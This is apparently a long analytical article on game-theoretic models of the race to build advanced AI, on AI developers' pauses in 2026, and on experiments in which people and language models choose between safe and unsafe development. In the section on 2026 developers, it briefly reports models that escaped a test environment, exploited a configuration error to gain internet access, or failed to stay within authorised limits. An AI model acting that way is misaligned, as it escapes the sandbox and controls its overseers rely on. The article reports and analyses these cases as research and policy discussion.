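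Profits earned before AGI arrives can have the opposite effect. Suppose each country chooses one speed and keeps to it, the cost is 30, and a country that races alone earns 2 more in each round than it would if both paced. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the risk of disaster outweighs the extra income. If the chance is below one in six, the extra income lasts long enough to make racing worthwhile, even though the one-off game is a stag hunt. Countries may therefore find it hardest to hold back while AGI still seems far away.

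### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar division with a different model. In this model, both sides can stop, and each gets 0 if neither builds a superintelligent AI. A side that wins the race and controls its AI gains W, and the other side loses W. With probability q, the winner loses control and each side loses D. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out, leaving each side with an expected loss of qD.

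The table uses a W of 10 and a D of 90.

| | One side's payoff | If q is 5% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival pauses | (1 − q)W − qD | 5 | −10 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −qD | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14 | −26 |

Racing against a rival who pauses is worthwhile only if the first row is above zero, which means that

q < W/(W + D)

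With these numbers the dividing line is 10%. At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, a side that doubts that its rival will pause may still race. If q is 20% and the rival races with probability r, the expected payoff is −26r from pausing and −10 − 8r from racing, so pausing is better if r is below about 56%. This threshold falls to about 37% if q is 15% and rises to about 89% if q is 50%. A treaty would therefore need a way for each side to check that the other is complying, even if neither wants to cheat.

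As the post points out, the 10% line doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, but the harm from losing does affect how much a side must trust its rival before pausing. If that harm were 40 instead of 10, a q of 20% would still give a stag hunt, but pausing would be best only if the rival's chance of racing was below a third. The prospect of a terrible loss to China therefore makes pausing a bigger gamble, but it doesn't prove that racing is always best.

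In the post, as in RAND's model, racing is the best response to a rival who is certain to race. This result rests on the assumption that the first superintelligent AI can stop any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Suppose instead that when both sides race, both finish their systems, each has an independent 20% chance of losing control, and one failure is enough for disaster. The chance of disaster is then 36%, and each side's payoff is about −32. Pausing against a racing rival gives −26, so pausing is now best whatever the rival does. The post's author accepts this possibility in a reply to a comment and notes that the result depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause a disaster.

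### Whose numbers count

The main objection to the stag hunt is that decision-makers may rate victory far higher, or the danger far lower, than assumed here. If W were 90, as large as D, the line would be at 50%. One commenter on the post suggested that winning could matter as much as extinction to someone who expects the winner's values to shape the whole future, and added that a leader might hope a powerful AI would save them from ageing and death. A leader who puts q at 1% would race against a pausing rival unless they thought disaster was at least 99 times as bad as victory was good.

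Public estimates of the risk don't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. With the numbers in the table, 10% is exactly the threshold, so a slightly higher value for winning would change which game the developers are playing. These figures may also not be estimates of q, the chance that the winner of a race loses control, because someone's overall estimate of catastrophe may already allow for the possibility that developers slow down.

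The two governments may also disagree about q. Suppose one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would pause if it trusted the first to pause too, but it knows the first will race, so it also races, expecting −18 rather than the −26 it would expect from pausing alone. One government that dismisses the risk is enough to start the race, much as a few aggressors were enough in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, and they list differing perceptions among the features their model lacks.

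### Doubts about the prize

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| | Race alone | Both pace | Both race | Pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting more of the risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
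| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The added risks include a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, misuse by whoever controls it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each obey their users. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would not remove these risks, and laws and institutions take time to adapt. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system does little to help a developer who can't stop without falling behind.

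Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that gaining this advantage might require a long lead, and that rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that run it. They concede that AI which rapidly improves itself could create such a lead, but argue that it would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control.

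The step that counts more risks lowers the payoff for mutual racing but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt only after the later steps lower the payoff for racing alone and raise the payoff for mutual restraint. The increase for mutual restraint is questionable because it includes benefits, such as joint safety research, that two countries wouldn't get merely by both slowing down. Subtracting the added risks from the payoff for racing alone as well might strengthen the case for a stag hunt, since a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe.

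Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race. This effect can make pausing the better choice even at a q of 5%, where the post's model gives a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival has a 90% chance of racing when it sees the country race, but only a 20% chance when it sees the country pause, then racing is worth about −3.6 to the country and pausing −2.8. The example requires a rival that races mainly out of fear, because one that simply maximised the payoffs in the table would race even if the country had paused.

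### What developers did in 2026

Several voluntary pauses took place in 2026, although Dasdan had written in December 2025 that such pauses "fail to materialize". There was also one retreat from a promise to pause that year.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it revised its safeguards policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

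A version of the RAND model shows why a lead might matter. Suppose the danger depends on whether the winner raced or paced, and a leading developer has an 85% chance of beating a racing rival if it paces and 90% if it races. Racing adds only 4 to its expected prize, so pacing is better if c is above about 5. For a developer with no lead, the threshold was 80. Anthropic's change shows that it was unwilling to commit to pausing alone, but not which game it is in, because a cautious player does badly against a racing one in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

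OpenAI then paused training twice. In August it stopped some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September it paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found before restarting.

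These pauses are evidence against the claim that full speed is always a developer's best choice. They are weaker evidence that the race is a stag hunt, because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. A developer whose agents break into other organisations' systems risks lawsuits and lost customers, whatever its rivals do. In the RAND example, if such risks lowered a developer's payoff from racing by more than 20, pacing would be its best choice against any rival. An 11-day pause may also have done OpenAI very little harm.

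OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A company that holds back an unreliable product gives up revenue, but it can still develop the next model at full speed.

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that neither a safety incident nor a credible worry about one had caused the delay. Anthropic also decided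 to wait 14 days after training each new model before using it in research to make the next one more capable.

The sacrifice was limited, though. The delay was for at least six weeks and smaller research projects continued, but Anthropic said it might extend the delay if its security work fell short, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment.

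Slowing down may even have been profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, argued that a slower pace suits the laboratories because each new model costs much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. That rise is poor evidence by itself, because a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day. But if restraint attracts investors, staff or favourable laws, a developer might slow down even if it didn't expect rivals to follow.

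The companies' statements are even harder to interpret. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. A developer in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would have the same reason to say it, because it also wants its rivals to slow down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Amodei has called for binding federal rules, but these would hold back Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, so a developer in either game might support them.

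Developers' speed may also affect their rivals' choices, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue happens between countries. Anthropic hopes its example will lead other companies to adopt safer practices, but it has to stay near the front to set that example. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this encourages the others to race.

None of these cases tests Bessent's claim about China, because American companies can slow down a little relative to one another while still trying to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. To tell the two games apart, we would need to see what a developer or government does when it is confident that its rivals have slowed down. It would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma and hold back in a stag hunt. The pauses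 of 2026 were too short and involved too few developers to give anyone that confidence.

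## Models of AI developers choosing between speed and safety

In the two-choice games, a country either races or paces. Real developers can also choose how much safety to give up for speed, and researchers have built several models of that choice. In most of them, competition makes developers less careful than they would jointly like to be. Their results seem to differ on whether extra rivals add to the danger and whether rivals should see each other's progress.

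### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

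A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The capability range µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the best team can be up to 2 points more capable than the worst, while a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point.

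Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now less likely to succeed. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

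s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, two teams take full care and there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, which each of the five does only a fifth of the time, but cutting corners improves its chance of winning by as much as it does with two teams. All five end up worse off, because each has an 8% chance of building a successful AI, compared with 20% if all of them took full care.

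Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the chance of disaster when teams know more. The table shows it for the same enmity and capability range.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. With two teams and an enmity of 1, this is c/2. A team with the highest possible capability, 2, takes full care, while a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5. Weak teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win, so they seldom suffer the consequences of their carelessness. The winner has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and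 the risk of disaster is 33%.

When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, again up to 1. At an enmity of 1, the second team would rather drop all its precautions than let the leader win, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. The average lead falls from 2/3 with two teams to 1/3 with five.

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but it isn't always highest when capabilities are public. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 1, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the risk is 60% at an enmity of 1 and 20% at 0.5, because each team has less to gain from beating the others.

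### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a disaster but delays its arrival. They found that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

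A simpler example, with illustrative numbers and no benefit from arriving early, shows how this can happen. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a disaster costs every firm 100. The chance of disaster is 30% if the winner spent all its resources on safety, plus half a percentage point for each 1% it spent on speed instead. As in Tullock's contest, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed.

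With two equal firms, each spends 28% of its resources on speed in equilibrium. If one of them moved another 1% of its resources to speed, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.9 percentage points. Winning gains the firm 100 if the AGI is safe, which has a 56% chance, so this would add about 0.5 to its expected payoff. But the firm wins half the time, and when it does, a disaster would be half a percentage point more likely. A disaster turns the gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so the added risk would lower its expected payoff by the same amount.

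Now suppose five firms share the same resources and each still spends 28% on speed. A firm that moved another 1% to speed would gain about 0.3 and lose only 0.2, because it wins a fifth of the time. The firms therefore increase their spending on speed to 40%.

| Firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Expected value of AGI to the winner | Payoff of a firm that races | Payoff if it drops out and the others carry on |
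|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 44% | 12 | −16 | −44 |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 0 | −40 | −50 |
| 10 | 43% | 52% | −3 | −47 | −52 |

The critical market size in this example is five firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical size in their own model. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the market is below that size and a negative one when it is above, but firms race even then. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. With ten firms in the example, a firm loses 47 by racing and 52 by dropping out, although all ten would get 0 if nobody built AGI.

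The two firms would also get more if neither built AGI, although the prize is worth having to the winner. A market below the critical size can therefore still leave its members worse off. The critical size is very sensitive to the lowest possible risk assumed. It would be three firms if that risk were a third instead of 30%, while with a lowest risk of 25%, no number of firms would make the prize's value negative.

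Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on speed, but above that size it can make AGI more dangerous. They also found that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower and safer approach, because its rivals respond by slowing down too.

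### Keeping pace with safety research

The firms in these two models can't watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and the level of capability it can handle is called the safety threshold. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster arrives given that it has not yet happened. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

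Before a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(aA − bB)

The parameter a measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and b measures how much its rival's capability lowers that profit. Fudenberg and Koh assumed that a is greater than b, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

The simplest version has a constant hazard h above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If both race, their profits grow at the rate a − b, and the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as extra discounting. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g, profits grow at only g(a − b) but there is no hazard. For each unit of current profit, the values are:

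- Both race: 1/(r + h − (a − b))
- Both pace: 1/(r − g(a − b))

Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing for both firms if

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, rescaled to years, a = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3. With these values, joint pacing is better than joint racing if the hazard is above 5% a year.

The hazard cutoff for slowing down is higher when a firm's rival always races. Suppose a firm at the safety threshold has a lead worth one year of racing. If it paces, it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up two years later, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a, or 10% a year. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10% a year. When both firms pace, each still gives up 10% but gets back (1 − g)b, or 5%, because its rival's capability grows more slowly, so the cutoff is only 5%.

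The table gives each payoff in years of the firm's current profit. In the third column, the leader paces until its rival catches up, and then both race.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Leader slows while its rival races | Both pace from a tie | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 3.89 | 4.00 | only racing |
| 9% | 3.45 | 3.40 | 4.00 | racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 3.22 | 4.00 | only pacing |

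At a hazard of 9% a year, the firms face a situation like the stag hunt, whereas at 3% both prefer to race. The race is still dangerous at 3%, because the yearly hazard adds up to a 45% chance of disaster in 20 years. The firms accept that risk because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs them only their profits. Most of the harm would then fall on outsiders, and appealing to the firms' own interests would not stop them. If the firms also cared about losses to society, they would pace at lower hazards.

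In Fudenberg and Koh's full model, the hazard can rise as capability moves further above the threshold. The same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard rises with capability, patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

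Restraint also has to start early enough. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety research to catch up lose growth and still face the risk. If safety is far behind, the firms keep racing, even when the hazard is high enough that they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

Restraint is even harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. In this version of the model, each firm sees its rival's new models only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead, and its rival can't catch up later because both then race at the same top speed. In the example, if the hazard is 9% a year, firms can sustain joint pacing only if the lag is no longer than about six years. At 6% a year, the lag must be under 11 months. Above 10%, firms can sustain pacing whatever the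 lag, and below 5% they can't sustain it at all. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think firms can benefit from letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, concludes that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy. For example, suppose deploying first is worth 100, deploying second is worth 20, and the expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases. Deploying first is then worth 80 more, whether that loss is 50 or 5,000.

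The loss doesn't cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a leader that slows down lowers the hazard while it stays ahead, and its rival may slow down too. Warnings of catastrophe should therefore influence a self-interested developer only if it believes its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. The danger could even encourage racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that people become more impatient as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing it.

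### A race with assumed numbers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster competing laboratories would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

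Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the future value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and the first to complete the takeoff is the most likely winner. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are tied.

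| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Laboratories choose separately, but the prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, without counting losses to anyone else. It permits very little capability research, but Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a laboratory's computing power would be more than all it had at the start.

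Laboratories move much faster in the race than under a common rule because a laboratory that delays alone loses more and improves safety less. At the racing speed, another month of delay reduces a laboratory's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize, a total of 2.75%. It also achieves only a third of the safety gain from all three laboratories delaying together. A laboratory will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by all three would lower the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the takeoff, by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, nobody's odds of winning change and the industry gets the whole safety gain, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

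How much of the danger comes from the prize and how much from the shared hazard depends on which is addressed first. Making the prize independent of speed first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the fall that the common rule achieves. Making each laboratory count the full hazard of its own research first cuts the risk to 33%, and the prize then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the fall. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

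The split also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. The table shows Gan's results for two assumed levels.

| Share of the difference in risk due to the prize | If full speed carries a 75% risk | If full speed carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the prize's effect first | 91% | 69% |
| Removing the shared-hazard problem first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

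None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the 50% share for capability research, then adjusted how strongly the prize depends on speed until racing laboratories chose that share. The model therefore can't be used to test whether laboratories race this hard, and the finding that the prize matters so much follows partly from these choices. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no adjustment to how strongly the prize depends on speed would make a 50% share an equilibrium.

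The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows while the laboratories wait. If it didn't, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and they would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff ends.

Racing laboratories would offset part of the benefit of more safety research by doing more capability research. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending, a common rule on capability research would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

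Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06%, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. With a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to a small cut. Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that restraint will spread.

Open source has a much larger effect in the model. Suppose every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. None can then get ahead, so working faster no longer improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. A laboratory that does more research also advances the other two. Its research has a third of the industry's effect on both the shared arrival date and the shared hazard, so it weighs them in the same proportion as the industry would. If all three do this, their average research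 share falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, a delay in publishing would give a laboratory back some of its head start, laboratories could keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also get the findings.

### What another rival changes

The four models differ in what they say about extra rivals and extra information.

| Model | More rivals | More information |
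|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | usually more dangerous | more dangerous than complete ignorance |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | more dangerous when they share a fixed pool of resources | not a main subject |
| Fudenberg and Koh | always two firms | makes restraint easier |
| Gan | more dangerous in the calibrated cases | full publication slows the race |

An extra rival makes each developer less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, which encourages risk-taking, but the rival may also be more capable than any existing team. This second effect explains the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which more teams lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and the capability range is 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five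 teams is rarely weak.

The models also differ in what adding a rival involves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide the same resources among more firms, as if one company split in two. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power. He first assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many laboratories there are. The risk is then 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, each laboratory may do less research as the industry grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five laboratories.

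Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found the opposite effect. In his model, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but each additional player makes them less reckless. In equilibrium, all of them choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. Polborn is also one of the three economists who found that fragmentation increases risk, so the contrast comes from the models' different assumptions. To predict the danger, one would therefore need to know what resources a new AI developer brings and how its carelessness affects everyone else, as well as how many developers there are.

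### When information makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues' case for ignorance and Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness apply to different situations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond later. If they learn about capabilities, they can discover that the race is close and that a small cut in safety could win it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can speed up if a rival breaks away. Openness helps them because a firm gains less from cheating if its rival responds quickly.

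A report from an outside evaluator could both tempt laboratories to cut corners and deter them from doing so. If the report shows that two laboratories are level, each learns that cutting corners might put it ahead, but each also expects the evaluator to expose any attempt. The report is more likely to help if it is part of regular monitoring and the laboratories can respond before a lead becomes permanent. A one-off disclosure near the end of a race could do more harm than good.

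In Gan's model, open-source laboratories share their discoveries as well as news of their progress. A laboratory that only learns that its rival is ahead may race harder, but the rival's findings would let it catch up. An outside evaluator who reports how capable a laboratory's internal models are, but not how it built them, therefore makes secret racing easier to detect without removing the advantage of being first.

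## Experiments with people and language models in AI race games

The race models assume that developers work out their best responses, and researchers have begun to test this assumption by having people and AI systems play these races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy.

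### The rules of the race

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earn points, and 100 points are worth £2. The table shows one player's points for a round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback. The loser gets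 no prize and can't suffer a setback.

The points from a single round make the game a deadlock, because both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe, but the prize and the risk change the game. The next table shows a player's expected total over an average race if each player sticks to one choice.

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
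|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If players could only follow these two plans, the game would still be a deadlock at the 10% cap and a stag hunt at the other two caps. It would be a prisoner's dilemma at caps from roughly 13% to 51%, but the experiment tested none in that range.

However, players can change their choice every round, and a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, so the temptation to defect remains at every cap. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, for example, that one choice brings a 10% risk of a setback and an expected 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

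### How often people chose Unsafe

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap. They also expected people's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task to predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held. The last column of the table shows the risk a winner would face after choosing Unsafe at the average rate.

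| Cap on risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Winner's risk of a setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

People were somewhat less careful with the 10% cap, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for nationality and allowed for partners influencing each other. The researchers had added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

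A model in which players copy whoever earns more fits these results poorly. At its main settings, the researchers' version predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time with a 10% cap, 98% with a 60% cap and 2% with a 90% cap. To match what people did, the researchers had to make copying much more random. At the best-fitting settings, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more. The adjusted model can reproduce the average rates, but this is weak evidence that it explains them.

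### Rivals, first moves and falling behind

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, which resembles tit for tat. In one analysis, someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the researchers' pre-planned analysis, which gave each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the same person's chance would rise only to about 57%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also did not assign the rival's moves at random, so an experiment with a computerised rival that moved randomly would give a better estimate.

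The evidence for early momentum is weaker. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later, but in the fullest analysis, an Unsafe first choice would raise a 50% chance of choosing it later to only about 55%, and the result was again not statistically significant. These people may simply have preferred Unsafe from the start.

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but its statistics only partly support the idea that players who fall behind take more risks. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further ahead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. After a player's own Unsafe choice, however, players who were further ahead were estimated to take slightly more risks. An analysis that combined these cases found no clear effect of position.

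People who did take more risks when behind may have been calculating rather than afraid. A player who is behind and stays behind gets no prize and faces no setback, so choosing Unsafe doesn't lower their score. With a 90% cap, the loser can even expect more points than the winner. Someone who plays tit for tat against a rival who always chooses Unsafe finishes half a step behind and expects about 17 points, while the rival expects 12.

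### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared them with the human participants. The researchers call these frontier models, but five of the seven are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' systems. In each race, the same model ran both companies.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was lower for GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%), and higher for the three Gemini models (73% to 83%). The table shows how people and five of the models responded to the cap on risk.

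| Player | Unsafe choices with a 10% cap | With a 60% cap | With a 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
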